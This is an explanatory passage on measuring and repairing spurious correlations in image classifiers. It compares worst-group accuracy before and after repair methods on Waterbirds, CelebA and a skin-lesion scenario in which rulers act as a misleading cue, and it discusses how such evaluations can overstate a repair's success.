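The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the network's accuracy on the combination of label and cue where it performs worst. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports it for two repair methods that do not use group labels in training. CVaR DRO concentrates on the training images with the largest errors. LfF trains a second network that learns the easy cue, then gives more weight to the images this second network misclassifies. For comparison, the last row repeats the result of retraining with Group DRO on UNBOX's groups.

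| Waterbirds training images | Repair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of birds on the usual background | CVaR DRO | 64.9% | 73.1% |
| 95% of birds on the usual background | LfF | 64.9% | 79.1% |
| All birds on the usual background | CVaR DRO | 46.4% | 58.0% |
| All birds on the usual background | LfF | 46.4% | 61.5% |
| Standard version | DRO with discovered groups | 62.6% | 88.6% |

Knowing the groups, even approximately, seems to help more than any rule for guessing which images are difficult, although the last row comes from a different study with its own starting network. On CelebA, Carnemolla and colleagues used the same procedure and reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.0 percent, which matched training with the true groups. The repairs in the table did not lower average accuracy where the comparison reports it. With LfF, for instance, average accuracy rose from 90.7 to 91.9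 percent in the 95 percent version.

Hospitals face harder conditions than these benchmarks. Delzer and Bender therefore used only 1,000 images for training and validation in four of their five datasets, with a cue that matched the label in up to 98 percent of each class. The rarest groups each had eight training images and two validation images. If all four groups had to match the smallest, a balanced set for DFR would contain just 32 images. With two validation images, a group's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, so it is hard to tell which settings work best.

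Under these conditions, the explanation-based methods (CFKD and the two ClArC variants) generally did better than DFR and Group DRO, and CFKD improved networks most consistently. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers, so a comparison by another team would be useful. In CFKD's experiments, an unbiased model can replace the human expert, but a hospital that had such a model would not need to repair its network.

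### Has the cue gone, or has the test stopped finding it?

Worst-group accuracy can improve while much of the problem remains. Suppose that a positive score means melanoma, and that every mole in the test set scores below −0.4 without a ruler. Before the repair, a ruler adds 0.8 to the score, enough to cause false alarms. Afterwards it adds 0.3, and accuracy on moles with rulers rises to 100 percent. But the ruler still raises every score, and a new mole that scores −0.2 without a ruler would become a false alarm with one. Measuring how much the ruler changes the score, as well as counting errors, would reveal this.

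The way the final network is chosen can also make a repair look more effective than it is. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares use group labels to make this choice, even those designed to train without them. The network kept for each method is the version with the highest worst-group accuracy. A hospital can select a network this way for rulers once it has labelled them, but not for a cue it has not noticed, such as ink marks around the lesion, which the repaired classifier may now rely on instead.

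Some repairs leave the cue in the network. DFR changes only the last layer, so the earlier layers still encode rulers as well as they did before, and a probe would still detect them. This is harmless as long as the last layer gives them little weight, but retraining that layer later on unbalanced photographs could bring the flaw back. Suppressing a direction does try to remove the cue, but Delzer and Bender warn that if the layers before the suppressed one continue to train, they may represent the cue along a new direction. Shu's four groups of filters suggest that the cue could also survive because information present throughout a layer may not fit into a single direction.

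The most convincing check is to repeat the intervention that exposed the flaw, with material not used in the repair. For the skin classifier, this means taking photographs from another hospital and adding scale bars at new positions and angles, in designs absent from the training images. The test should include melanomas as well as moles, because a classifier that had become less likely to report melanoma in any image would also raise fewer false alarms.
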